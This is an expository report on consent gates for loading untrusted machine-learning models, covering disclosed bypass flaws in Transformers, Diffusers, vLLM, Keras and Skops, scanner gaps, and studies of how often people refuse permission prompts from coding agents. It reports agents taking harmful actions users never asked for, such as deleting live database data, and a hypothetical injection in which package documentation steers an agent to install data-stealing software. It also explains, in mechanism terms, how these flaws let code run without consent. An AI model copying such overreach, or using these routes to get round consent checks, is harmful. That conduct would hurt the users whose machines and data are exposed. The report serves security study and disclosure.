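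PyTorch also has a function that downloads a weights file from a web address and opens it. According to documentation last updated in July 2026, this function still sets weights_only to False by default, though PyTorch recommends turning it on for untrusted sources. A developer who keeps the default gets no prompt and no protection against a hostile pickle file.

Keras, a library for building neural networks, has a similar setting, safe_mode, for a different problem. A Keras model can include a Lambda layer, which applies a Python function that the developer wrote, and the model file can store that function as code. By default, safe_mode is on, and Keras stops with an error when a file contains such a layer. If the user turns safe_mode off, Keras restores the function, which runs when somebody uses the model. safe_mode itself doesn't let the user approve one function and reject another, so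 the user has to decide about the whole file.

Skops, a library for sharing models made with scikit-learn, has the most specific gate of the five. A Skops file records the type of every object in the model. The user can call a function that lists the types Skops does not already accept, review them, and pass the acceptable ones to the loader. Any type the user leaves out causes an error. Unlike Transformers, Skops shows users what they are being asked to approve. But judging the list takes some knowledge of Python libraries, and a program can pass the whole list to the loader without anyone looking at it.

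### How safetensors removes part of the question

Pickle files need a gate only because pickle can call functions. Hugging Face developed safetensors to prevent a model file from running code. A safetensors file starts with the length of an index, followed by the index, which lists each block of weights with its name, number type, shape and position. The weights come last. For example, a two-by-two block of 16-bit numbers takes up 8 bytes, so its entry gives the type as F16, the shape as 2 by 2, and the position as bytes 0 to 8. A loader reads the index and copies the numbers into memory. No part of the format can name a function, so a loader that works correctly does not run code from the file.

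Users can require safetensors by turning on use_safetensors, which makes Transformers stop with an error if a repository has no safetensors file, instead of falling back to pickle. For anyone whose models are available in that format, this works better than a prompt because there is no decision to get wrong. But Kellas and colleagues found that in March 2025, the repositories that offered only pickle included 29 of the 100 most downloaded on Hugging Face, and more than 500 models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel.

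The safetensors format prevents code from running when the weights are opened, but it doesn't affect the other files in a repository. A model with safetensors weights and an unusual architecture needs its Python files, so the user still sees the trust_remote_code prompt.

### Custom code on five model hubs

The trust_remote_code question can come up more often when more models need custom code. From a list of 15 model hubs, Siddiq and colleagues kept the five that let them list every repository, load models through standard functions and run custom code. They counted a repository if it had a custom-code label or contained a file with a name that loading libraries look for. They also compared the hubs' protections as of October 2025, using documentation, published source code and issue trackers.

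| Hub | Repositories with custom code | Review before publication | Automatic scanning | Warnings to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 36,697 of 2,107,935 (1.74%) | None by people | Every upload | Banners and file badges on the site |
| OpenCSG | 6,165 of 192,556 (3.20%) | None required | None documented | None documented |
| ModelScope | 3,193 of 68,736 (4.65%) | None | None documented | Only after download |
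| OpenMMLab | 16 of 16 | Maintainers review every contribution | None documented | None documented |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 of 26 | None | None documented | Prompts through trust_repo |

None of the five hubs isolates custom code from the rest of the user's machine while a model loads.

The comparison makes PyTorch Hub look better than it was, because in October 2025 it still just warned users by default, and it prompted them only if they had chosen a different value for trust_repo. The count of Hugging Face repositories could also be too high, since a file with a suspicious name doesn't prove that a model needs it. And because 1.74% is a share of repositories, a heavily used model with custom code, such as DeepSeek-R1, counts the same as an abandoned experiment. Few people ever load most repositories, so the share of loads that would raise the question could be well above or below 1.74%.

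If it is anywhere near that low, people who choose models with common architectures would rarely see the trust_remote_code question. They would have less chance to get used to approving it than they would with the hypothetical gate on unsigned models, which would appear almost every time. People who try new kinds of models would see the question more often. The number of new repositories with custom code on Hugging Face rose from a few dozen a month in late 2022 to a peak of 4,898 in April 2025, when Meta and Alibaba both released major models.

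A careful user might look for a scan result before answering the prompt. Siddiq and colleagues ran several of the scanners that Hugging Face relies on, including PickleScan, and the scanners found nothing in the Python code that loading could reach. These tools mainly examine stored weights files, so a clean result is weak evidence about the custom code the user is asked about.

Tools that do read Python code produced many findings, most of them unhelpful. Bandit, which looks for insecure patterns, flagged 2,824 of the 36,697 Hugging Face repositories, but 78% of its findings were assert statements, which are routine checks that programmers write. YARA, which searches for known malware signatures, flagged 2,562 repositories, and 83% of its matches were for the signature of a 3D graphics format. Some other findings were more serious, such as unsafe loading of pickle files, but these are mostly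 weaknesses that an attacker might exploit, not signs of an attack. A user who ran these tools before answering the consent prompt would have to sort through many alerts and might still not learn whether the publisher was hostile.

### How a question becomes a setting

Answering the same question every time a program runs is tedious, and the error messages include instructions for turning it off. In late 2025 the developers of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers, followed those instructions. llama.cpp includes scripts that help developers convert a model into its own format, GGUF. One of them runs the original model so that the developer can compare its output with the converted copy's. For models with custom code, this script used to stop and show the Transformers question.

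The llama.cpp change *model-conversion : add trust_remote_code for orig model run* adds trust_remote_code=True to the script's calls that load the configuration, tokenizer and weights. In the change's description, the developer shows the prompt answered with N and lists avoiding the prompt as a reason for the change. The developer considered this a safe default because people have to download the models they convert and would expect to run any custom code that comes with them.

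That reasoning is somewhat persuasive. Comparing a converted model with the original requires running the original, so if the original needs custom code, a user who refuses to run that code can't make the comparison. The script is also a tool for developers, who are more likely than most people to know what loading a model involves.

But downloading a file is different from agreeing to run it, and copying a model onto a disk does not make it safer. Transformers treats the two steps separately, and the prompt that llama.cpp removed was about a model in a folder on the user's own machine. In June 2026 the Transformers developers extended the same rule to another kind of custom code. Until then, according to *Require trust_remote_code to run a local-directory custom_generate*, the library ran a repository's text-generation code without approval if the repository was in a local folder. Now that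 code also needs trust_remote_code.

The llama.cpp change also moves the decision from the script's users, who used to decide about each model, to one developer, who has said yes for every model. Users who would have said no don't get the chance unless they read the script first.

A setting can be narrower than this. NVIDIA's *bridge.models.hf_pretrained.utils*, part of its software for converting models, has a built-in list of safe publishers that includes Google, DeepSeek and Moonshot. If a program doesn't specify whether to allow custom code, a function decides, apparently by checking this list. Users still see no prompt for those publishers, but repositories from unlisted publishers don't get the same approval.

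Fixed settings put a ceiling on what a prompt can achieve. Let f be the share of harmful loads that go through programs in which somebody has already written yes, and let r be the refusal rate among people who still get to choose. Then

refusal overall = (1 − f) × r

With the invented values from the first section (coverage 0.8, enforcement 0.95 and r = 0.3), an f of one half would lower overall refusal from 0.3 to 0.15, and the gate would stop about 11% of harmful loads instead of 23%. Even if everybody who saw the question answered no, the gate would stop only 38%. A better-worded prompt can raise r but not f, because the wording doesn't affect whether the prompt appears.

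### Is a copied setting informed consent?

People disagree about how much consent a developer gives by writing trust_remote_code=True. In *Security considerations for trust_remote_code=True*, a discussion among users and developers of Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generation models, one participant called the setting a "soft" consent, worried that people copy it from tutorials. Another, giving a personal opinion, asked why adding a specific argument with a specific value should count as soft. This person argued that developers should never copy code into production without understanding and reviewing it, and that the feature exists so that people can load their own custom code, which doesn't mean they should run code from anonymous strangers.

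There is a good case for the second view. The setting has a plain name and is off by default, so developers are unlikely to turn it on by accident. It also stays in the code, so a colleague or security team can search a company's programs for `trust_remote_code=True` and ask about each case, whereas a `y` typed into a terminal isn't recorded there. A developer who reads the model's code and then turns on the setting has given better consent than someone who answers a prompt within its 15-second limit.

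Siddiq and colleagues' study helps show how well this describes real developers. They searched GitHub, Stack Overflow and Hugging Face's forums for posts about trust_remote_code and trust_repo, and two of them judged the results for relevance. Their agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), and a senior colleague settled the differences. They kept 612 posts, most of them GitHub issues and pull requests, and labelled the concerns in each one.

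Many of the posters misunderstood the setting. Some thought it only let the library load metadata (descriptive information about the model), when it actually lets a stranger's code run. Others confused it with choosing a version of the model and thought that doing either one did both. Many did not know which parts of a repository would run or what would restrict them. Some couldn't work out where in their program the setting belonged, and such users may well add it wherever it makes the error go away.

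These posts come mainly from people who had run into trouble, so they can't show how common each misunderstanding is among all users. But they show that some people who write trust_remote_code=True don't know what they have agreed to, so it's hard to argue that using the setting always amounts to informed consent.

The person who uploads a model also writes its description page, which usually includes example code for loading it. If the model needs custom code, the example normally sets trust_remote_code=True. Siddiq and colleagues note that these examples on Hugging Face have no warning beside the setting. An attacker can therefore supply both the hostile code and the line that approves it, and a user who copies the example never sees the prompt. The fake Privacy Filter's page also relied on people following its instructions when it told them to run a script.

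Reading the code first, as Hugging Face recommends, would address most of these objections, but it takes skill and time, and people often load a model to find out whether it is worth their time. Kellas and colleagues checked the flair model in a similar way and concluded that this was too much work for every user to do for every model.

The disagreement is partly about responsibility. Someone who copies a line without understanding it may deserve some blame for what follows, and the participant who rejected the word "soft" is right that nobody forced them to copy it. But blame has little bearing on how much harm the gate prevents. If most people who write the setting haven't looked at the code, a malicious model will get through just as easily whether or not they should have looked.

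The size of that group is unknown, and so is the share of people who decline when the prompt does appear. Siddiq and colleagues did not measure how often people decline, and there may be no published figure. PyTorch Hub records each approval in a file on the user's machine but does not record refusals, and the Transformers function that shows the prompt records neither. A refusal rate would have to come from an experiment that records people's answers as they load models, some of them hostile.

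## When the software does not obey the answer

A refusal protects people only if the software acts on it. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found several flaws that let a stranger's code run on machines whose owners had never agreed to run it. The victims would have seen no prompt or error. The most common cause is that a program checks for permission in one place and loads the code in another, so the check can miss code that then gets loaded.

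### A check in one place, loading in another

The image-generation library Diffusers had the simplest form of this fault. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) describes how Diffusers loads a model in two steps. First, it downloads the repository, reads the configuration and works out whether the model needs custom code. If the model does and trust_remote_code is off, loading stops with an error. Otherwise, the library then rereads the configuration from the copy on disk, works out again which Python file to use, and runs that file.

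Before version 0.38.0, the second step relied on the first to have stopped anything dangerous. Code could therefore get through whenever the second step found a Python file that the first had missed. Zaban and Shani, who work for the security firm Zafran, found two ways for this to happen, and a GitHub user called Vancir found three more:

- The two steps used different rules to decide whether a repository contained custom code, so the loader could run a file that the check had not counted.
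- The library checked the configuration and then fetched the rest of the repository in a separate request. If an attacker changed the repository between the two requests, the check saw a harmless version and the loader got a hostile one.
- A program can take a model from one repository and its custom code from another. The check searched the first repository's list of files, while the loader ran code from the second.
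- If the model was already in a folder on the user's machine, the library skipped the download and the check along with it. Custom code then ran whether it came from the hub or from the folder, which accounts for two of Vancir's variants.

The timing flaw was the hardest to exploit. Zaban and Shani measured a gap of about 0.3 seconds between the requests, and the victim had to be downloading the model for the first time. If a popular model had 10,000 first downloads a day, or one every 8.6 seconds, each change to the repository would have about a 3.5% chance of catching someone. The attacker would need nearly 30 changes per victim on average. Users who pinned the download to one exact version were safe from this flaw because both requests fetched the same files. The timing flaw scores 7.5 on the usual ten-point severity scale, and the others score 8.8.

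Hugging Face received Zafran's report on 19 March 2026 and released version 0.38.0 on 30 April. OSV's *Diffusers has a `trust_remote_code` bypass via `custom_pipeline` and local custom components* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, describes the repair. The developers moved the check from the download step to the function that fetches every custom Python file, whether from the hub, a local folder or a mirror site. All of Vancir's variants now end in an error. Every version before 0.38.0 is affected, and the maintainers regard upgrading as the only complete fix.

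I think this is the right kind of repair, because the developers didn't have to list every route by which code might arrive. The check will also cover any route added to Diffusers later, as long as that route uses the same function. The Hacker News put downloads of Diffusers at more than 8.1 million in July 2026, although most users presumably never loaded a hostile repository.

### When the answer comes from somebody else

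Moving the check to the point of loading works only if everything that loads code goes through it. Transformers had a route that bypassed the check. Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* explains how a model's configuration file, which is supposed to be plain data, could make the library run a stranger's Python code.

Transformers copied every entry in a downloaded configuration into its own internal settings, including some that only the library was meant to change. One of these settings determined which software computed attention, the calculation in which a model relates each token to the others. The setting could point to a repository on the hub. If the user had installed an optional package called kernels, Transformers would download Python code from that repository and import it without checking trust_remote_code.

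The model's own repository could look ordinary, with safetensors weights and a common architecture. A company that searched its programs for `trust_remote_code=True` would have found nothing, because the victim never set it. Each part of the design had a reasonable purpose, but the library removed the dangerous entry only when saving a configuration, not when reading one.

According to Pluto Security, this flaw, CVE-2026-4372, affected versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x. GitLab's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected, which seems too broad, since Pluto Security traced the flaw to a change made in August 2025. Version 5.3.0 came out on 4 March 2026, within ten days of the flaw being reported. It blocks the dangerous entries by name and requires trust_remote_code for attention software from outside an official Hugging Face account. Pluto Security would prefer the library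 to accept only approved entries, because a list of forbidden entries works only if developers anticipate every dangerous one.

Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions in the six months before the fix. The kernels package had about 1.7 million over the same period, less than 1% as many. Download counts include repeats and automated systems, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that far fewer machines were exposed than the larger number implies. Pluto Security replies that the need for kernels concentrated the risk, since machines with the package are often company systems that hold valuable credentials.

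Another flaw let a model's settings override the user's answer to the consent question. OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* describes how Transformers loaded LightGlue models, which match points between two images. The library read trust_remote_code from the model's own configuration file and used that value when loading the parts inside the model. An attacker could therefore approve their own code even if the user had explicitly refused. GitLab lists all Transformers versions before 5.5.0 as affected.

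Companies use vLLM to serve language models to many people at once, and administrators can set it not to trust custom code. But OSV's *vLLM has Hardcoded Trust Override in Model Files* (2026) reports that the developers had hardcoded trust_remote_code=True in two files, for Nemotron and Kimi models, so the setting applied when those files loaded parts of a model even if the administrator had turned it off. The flaw, CVE-2026-27893, affected versions from 0.10.1 until the fix in 0.18.0.

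The llama.cpp developers also hardcoded a yes, but their script stopped asking the user. vLLM let administrators refuse and then ignored the refusal, which is worse because an administrator who has refused has less reason to take other precautions. Two earlier patches had fixed the same kind of problem elsewhere in vLLM, but they missed these hardcoded values, which were in different parts of the code.

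### Saving the code before asking

A milder flaw made Transformers save a Python file before the user had answered the prompt. CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) reported on 1 September that the file stayed on the machine even if the user declined. Versions 4.52 to 4.56.2 asked first and then fetched the file, but version 4.57.0 reversed the order.

According to Hugging Face's statement in CERT/CC's corrected record of 24 September, an ordinary load was enough to save the file in versions 4.57.0 to 4.57.6. From version 5.0.0, the program also had to request custom text-generation code. Version 5.17.0, released on 9 September, fixed the problem.

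Hugging Face and the US cybersecurity agency CISA disagree about how serious the flaw was. CISA scored it 7.8, which implies that an attacker could take over the machine. Hugging Face scored it 4.3, because the saved code still couldn't run without consent. CERT/CC warned that loading a trusted model later might pick up the leftover file by mistake. Hugging Face replied that two repositories can't share a location, because the file's location includes a 40-character identifier for the version of the repository it came from. It invited the person who reported the flaw to demonstrate otherwise.

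Hugging Face has the stronger argument unless somebody produces that demonstration. The refusal stopped the code from running, which matters most. Still, a person who says no reasonably expects the software not to keep the file, and if an antivirus program or a security team found it later, someone would have to work out how it got there.

### Six flaws in two "safe" loaders

Keras's safe_mode and Skops exist specifically to make loading models safer. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) chose to study them in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* because both promise security while restoring a complete model, with its structure as well as its weights. They read the source code by hand and found six previously unknown vulnerabilities, each of which could let a model file run an attacker's code.

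| Loader | What went wrong | Identifier | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keras | A model file could name almost any Python function as one of its layers | CVE-2025-1550 | Version 3.9 accepts functions only from a short list of trusted modules |
| Keras | A model file could use Keras's own functions to turn safe_mode off | CVE-2025-8747 and CVE-2025-9906 | Tighter rules on what a file can use, and a ban on several internal functions |
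| Keras | safe_mode had no effect on files in the older HDF5 format | CVE-2025-9905 | Version 3.11.3 applies the setting to them |
| Skops | The type listed for approval had no connection to what the file did | CVE-2025-54413 | Version 0.12.0 checks the real type and lists the function too |
| Skops | The loader ignored part of the name that the user had approved | CVE-2025-54412 | Version 0.12.0 requires the name to match |
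| Skops | A tool for making model description pages switched to a pickle-based loader without warning | CVE-2025-54886 | Version 0.13.0 does this only with the user's permission |

Before this work, the public catalogue of security flaws had no entry for safe_mode and only one for Skops, probably because few people had looked for flaws in either.

Both loaders store a model's structure as JSON, a text format for data that can't run anything by itself. But the loader turns the names in the file into Python objects and functions, so the loader's safety depends on which names it accepts. The first fix in Keras limited the names mainly to Keras's own modules. The researchers then found that a file could use one of Keras's own functions to turn off the loader's protection. A researcher at JFrog independently reported a related way to misuse Keras's functions.

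Exploiting the HDF5 flaw took no such ingenuity. The format has always been able to store Python functions, and Keras didn't pass the safe_mode setting to the code that reads these files. A user could set safe_mode=True, load a malicious HDF5 file and get no warning that the setting had no effect.

The Skops flaws are the most troubling for consent gates, because they deceived users who did what they were supposed to do. In the first flaw, the list of types the user was asked to approve could show an ordinary one, such as a whole number, which the loader never used, while the file reached Python functions that can run any command. In the second, the user approved a two-part name, but the loader dropped the first part. The name could look like a piece of scikit-learn, but Skops would load a function with the same short name from a different Python module. Even an expert who read every line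 of the list could not have spotted the attack from it.

The third Skops flaw, which involved no list, was in the tool that builds a description page for a model. The tool loads the model to build the page. If the file was not in the Skops format, the tool used joblib, a loader based on pickle, without telling the user. It chose the loader by the file's contents, not its name, so a file with a Skops name could still get the unprotected loader.

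### What the scanners reported

Digregorio and colleagues tested, with Hugging Face's permission, whether the hub's scanners would catch a file that got past the loader. Several weeks after the six flaws became public, they uploaded an exploit for each, along with some Keras models for comparison. The site ran four scanners on every file: PickleScan, the antivirus program ClamAV, and tools from the security firms JFrog and Protect AI. It displayed the most severe result as the file's overall label.

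Hugging Face labeled three of the six exploits "Unsafe". The Keras exploit that turns safe_mode off got no overall label because JFrog's scan never finished, even after a second upload. The exploits for the first two Skops flaws were labeled "Safe" because Protect AI's tool returned "No issue" and JFrog's returned "not a model". None of the scanners supported Skops files, although Hugging Face had introduced the format.

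Two harmless Keras models with a Lambda layer were also wrongly labeled "Unsafe". The researchers chose this small set of files to probe weak points, so it can't give an error rate for the whole hub. But a consent gate that treated a "Safe" label as an accepted check would have let the two Skops exploits through without a prompt and asked users about the harmless Lambda models.

The fault seems easy to reduce. If no scanner can read a format, the site could label the file "not scanned", so that users would at least know it had not been checked.

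### How much comfort a setting gives

Digregorio and colleagues also surveyed people who load models, to find out how much these protections reassure them. They recruited through social media and by contacting professionals in universities and companies, and did not mention that the survey was about security. Of the 62 people who completed it, 53 had loaded or shared models, and the results cover only them. The main field was machine learning or AI for 33, cybersecurity for nine, and a related field such as data science or robotics for the other 11.

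The participants saw four short scripts for loading a shared model, rated their comfort with each from 1 to 10, and gave reasons for any discomfort.

| Script | Average comfort | Participants worried about code execution |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, safe_mode off | 4.5 | 44 of 53 |
| Keras, safe_mode on | 7.8 | 8 of 53 |
| PyTorch, weights_only off | 5.9 | 28 of 53 |
| PyTorch, weights_only on | 7.0 | 13 of 53 |

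Some of this increase is justified, because loading a Keras model is safer with safe_mode on than off. The participants also couldn't have known about flaws that were new to the Keras developers. But the Keras documentation promises only that safe_mode blocks unsafe Lambda layers, and people seem to have read a much broader promise into the name. Eight participants still worried about code execution, including four who worked mainly in cybersecurity and only four of the 44 from other fields.

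The name itself may affect people's comfort, which rose by 3.3 points with a setting called "safe" and by 1.1 points with one called "weights only". But the name may not explain the whole difference, because the researchers also told participants that the protected PyTorch script needed the model's code from a separate source, which may have worried some of them. A better test would give the same setting two different names.

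There are other reasons to be cautious about the numbers. The two Keras scripts differed only in the value of safe_mode, so participants could easily see what was being compared, which may have widened the gap. A statistical test shows that the rise in comfort was very unlikely to be due to chance, but it can't correct for recruitment through social media and personal contacts. The researchers call their findings indicative rather than representative.

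The survey also measured comfort rather than behaviour, since nobody had to decide whether to load a suspicious model. In a separate question, 39 of the 53 respondents said that getting models from a hub with scanners, such as Hugging Face, would make them more comfortable. A weak protection could do some harm as well as good if people who feel protected check less carefully, but the survey didn't test whether they do.

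### Ordinary bugs, or a limit on what a gate can do

It is reasonable to see these flaws as ordinary software bugs that developers fix. Every flaw described here has a fix, and Hugging Face fixed the configuration flaw in Transformers within ten days. Researchers found most of the flaws and reported them privately. Pluto Security's example of a real attack, the fake Privacy Filter, asked people to run a script and didn't need a flaw in any loader. An attacker who can persuade people that easily has little reason to look for a way around trust_remote_code.

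Google's security team was much less hopeful in its correspondence with Digregorio and colleagues. It at first declined to fix the HDF5 flaw, calling a fix infeasible, and said it would no longer treat safe_mode as a security boundary. In a private message, it wrote, "Loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code—models are code." It also said it did not speak for the Keras developers, who later fixed the flaw.

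The history of these loaders gives that view some support. Keras's first repair led to the second flaw, and vLLM's hardcoded values remained after two patches. Pluto Security points out that PyTorch disclosed a flaw in April 2025 that let a crafted file run code even with weights_only on. Digregorio and colleagues argue that the more a format can describe, the more ways an attacker has to misuse it, whether the file holds JSON or pickle instructions.

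But this argument depends on what a loader has to rebuild, and loaders differ. "Models are code" is too strong a claim for safetensors and ONNX. Safetensors files contain no function names that a loader could mishandle. ONNX, a format for exchanging models between libraries, allows a limited set of predefined operations. Digregorio and colleagues consider code execution through ONNX unlikely, though they add that the format is much less useful for further training. They did not examine safetensors.

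Keras and Skops try to rebuild almost any model and still reject the dangerous ones, so they have to tell good functions from bad ones. The trust_remote_code gate has an easier job because it only has to block all the code until someone approves it, without judging whether the code is safe. A single check at the point of loading could do that reliably, provided developers send every new feature through it. Transformers failed because its attention software had its own way of loading code, and that kind of mistake can happen whenever a library grows.

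Fixes also reach people slowly. The Transformers release notes for version 5.3.0 mentioned the fix in a line about kernels, without a severity rating or any mention of trust_remote_code. The public catalogue entry appeared 81 days later. Nearly three months after the release, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly installs. Digregorio and colleagues found something similar for Keras in March 2025, when two versions from 2023 were downloaded about 1.1 million and 900,000 times in the three weeks after a critical fix.

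These figures allow a rough estimate of enforcement. Let v be the share of loads that use a vulnerable version, and a the share of hostile models built to exploit the flaw. If the gate works in every other case, then

enforcement = 1 − (v × a)

If v is 0.23 and every hostile model uses the flaw, enforcement would be 0.77. If only one in ten uses it, enforcement would be about 0.98. Both values are probably too low for the configuration flaw in Transformers, because most of those installs lacked the kernels package.

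The effect of weaker enforcement depends on how often people refuse. With the earlier invented coverage of 0.8, lowering enforcement from 1 to 0.77 cuts the share of harmful loads stopped from 24% to about 18% if people refuse 30% of the time, and from 72% to about 55% if they refuse 90% of the time. Careful users lose about three times as much protection because the prompt was protecting them more to begin with.

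## How often people refuse when a prompt appears

How often people refuse to load hostile AI models when prompted is unknown, but researchers have measured how people respond to similar prompts from coding agents, which ask permission to run commands, and web browsers, which warn about dangerous sites. In a 2026 experiment, about 14% of people refused a coding agent's dangerous command, whereas in 2013 people heeded more than 90% of Firefox's malware warnings. The refusal rate for AI models could be near either figure, depending largely on how often the prompt appears and how often it is right.

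### A dangerous command in a coding session

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on a developer's machine. In manual mode, it asks the developer before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions instead.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that compared the two. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether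 the tester approved it. Approving did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Anthropic reports the 800 and the 6, and the other two numbers follow from the totals. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked and 5% of those it allowed, so people were less likely to notice the commands that got past the classifier. The classifier and testers together would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

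The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat, so the later commands were probably no harder to recognise. Most likely, people stop reading prompts they have seen many times. But testers who click without reading also get through more prompts, so the group that reached 50 could have contained more careless people to begin with. Anthropic did not report how the vendor chose the moment for the swap, which would help to separate the two explanations.

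### How far the result applies to models

The testers had no files or customers of their own to protect, and they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could hurt them. People might well be more careful on their own machines.

Other differences suggest the opposite. When a command is dangerous, the user can see at least some of its effect in the prompt, and Anthropic chose commands that were clearly dangerous. The Transformers prompt shows only a repository's name and address, which look much the same for a good model and a bad one. An attacker would also try to make the request look routine. People who decide from the prompt alone may therefore refuse hostile models barely more often than harmless ones.

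Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the result in the announcement that made auto mode the default. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, accepts that people approve prompts reflexively but points out that the classifier missed 11% of the commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about defending against malicious instructions. He imagines a software package whose documentation tells an agent to fetch model files with a command that actually installs data-stealing software. The command would not look dangerous to a person or a classifier.

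Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) was more modest about the classifier. It reported that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. Employees had refused some of these actions themselves. Anthropic warned that the classifier was no replacement for careful human review of important systems. The 13.6% figure is for typical testers, and a careful reviewer could do much better.

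An independent experiment found much higher refusal rates among people with no software background. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the user's tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 people who were asked to approve every action refused 59.6% of the unwanted ones and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones.

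The unwanted actions were mostly milder than the commands in Anthropic's study, which should have made refusals rarer. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport, unasked, to confirm a flight, but only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

Several things made refusing easier. The participants answered only 18 prompts, and each prompt described the action in plain language, including any amount of money or recipient. More than a third of the prompts concerned an unwanted action. Yan had also asked them beforehand how they felt about actions of this kind, which probably made them more alert. The experiment can't show which of these mattered most, but it shows that people don't approve everything.

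### What developers approve in their own projects

People approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use, according to Anthropic, which had put the figure at 93% in March. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for the work ahead.

The difference shows that people read some requests. It doesn't show that they would be 13 times more alert to danger if commands looked like plans, because a developer can reject a plan for being a bad way to do the job. Plans also appear less often and concern something the developer already has an opinion on.

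A 97% approval rate isn't proof of carelessness either, because most commands are harmless. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can send requests to an automated reviewer. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that the reviewer approved 99.1% of requests in a sample of OpenAI's internal use. In one illustrative set of 10,000 actions, 9,280 ran inside a restricted environment without needing approval, and the reviewer rejected seven of the other 720. Claude Code's users reject a larger share of prompts than the reviewer does, although the two products ask about different things. An approval rate is weak evidence of whether people reject the right requests, so the swapped command is more informative than the usage data.

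Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting data from a live database, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. In addition, a model graded the sessions.

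Many developers avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. About 5% had allowed every command. Another 43% had allowed any command that starts a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad, because a Python program can do almost anything the user can. 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

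Such a rule can also remove the prompt for a hostile model. People usually load models through Python, so an agent allowed to run any Python command could download a model and run its custom code with trust_remote_code enabled. The developer would see neither Claude Code's prompt nor the one in Transformers.

The same pattern appears at OpenAI, where Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of internal Codex users allowed every command beginning with "python". One settings file contained a permanent approval for a command that starts another copy of Codex with its checks turned off.

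These standing approvals lower the refusal rate in the same way as a fixed trust_remote_code=True. Suppose a quarter of harmful loads happen in sessions with prompts turned off, and people refuse 13.6% of the rest. Overall refusal is then 0.75 × 13.6%, or about 10%. With the invented coverage of 0.8 and enforcement of 0.95, the gate would stop about 8% of harmful loads. This estimate is rough because the 25% is a share of sessions, not of harmful loads.

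People seem less inclined to answer prompts one by one as they gain experience. New Claude Code users let it run without asking in about 20% of their sessions, rising to more than 40% after about 750 sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Some of them have surely learned what the agent does well. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect growing trust less than habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver.

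Some prompts also give people little to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that weak review by users contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without prompts, often to avoid hundreds of them in a session. In 31, some of them among the 80, the prompt lacked information users needed. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows everything in that script. The trust_remote_code prompt has the same weakness.

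### Knowing about the danger

Warning developers about attacks may not make them read prompts more closely. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one kind of action without close review. The share for each kind of action ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

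Developers who carefully check the code that agents write were hardly more careful with prompts. Of the 105 who closely reviewed most or all of that code, 61% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, people who looked at line-by-line lists of the agent's changes were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets without close review.

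Of the 147 respondents who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the 46 who reported no incidents or concerns. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. That adjustment matters because heavy users probably hear about more problems and also approve more actions.

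Developers who worked on systems where a failure could injure people also reported approving more often without close review, for six of the seven kinds of action. These are self-reports from a sample that wasn't meant to represent all developers. Approving a command without close review is also harmless if the command is safe. Still, 68% of respondents were very or extremely worried about leaking secrets, so a lack of concern can't explain the habit.

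### Browser warnings

The best evidence that people can heed a security prompt comes from web browsers. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) measured how often people continued past warnings in Firefox and Chrome, using 25,405,944 warnings shown mostly in May and June 2013. The warnings appeared during people's normal browsing, not in a lab study. The share of warnings that people continue past is called the clickthrough rate, so a lower rate means people heeded more of them.

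| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site may install malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be a phishing site, which imitates a real one to steal passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The browser can't confirm the site's identity from its certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |
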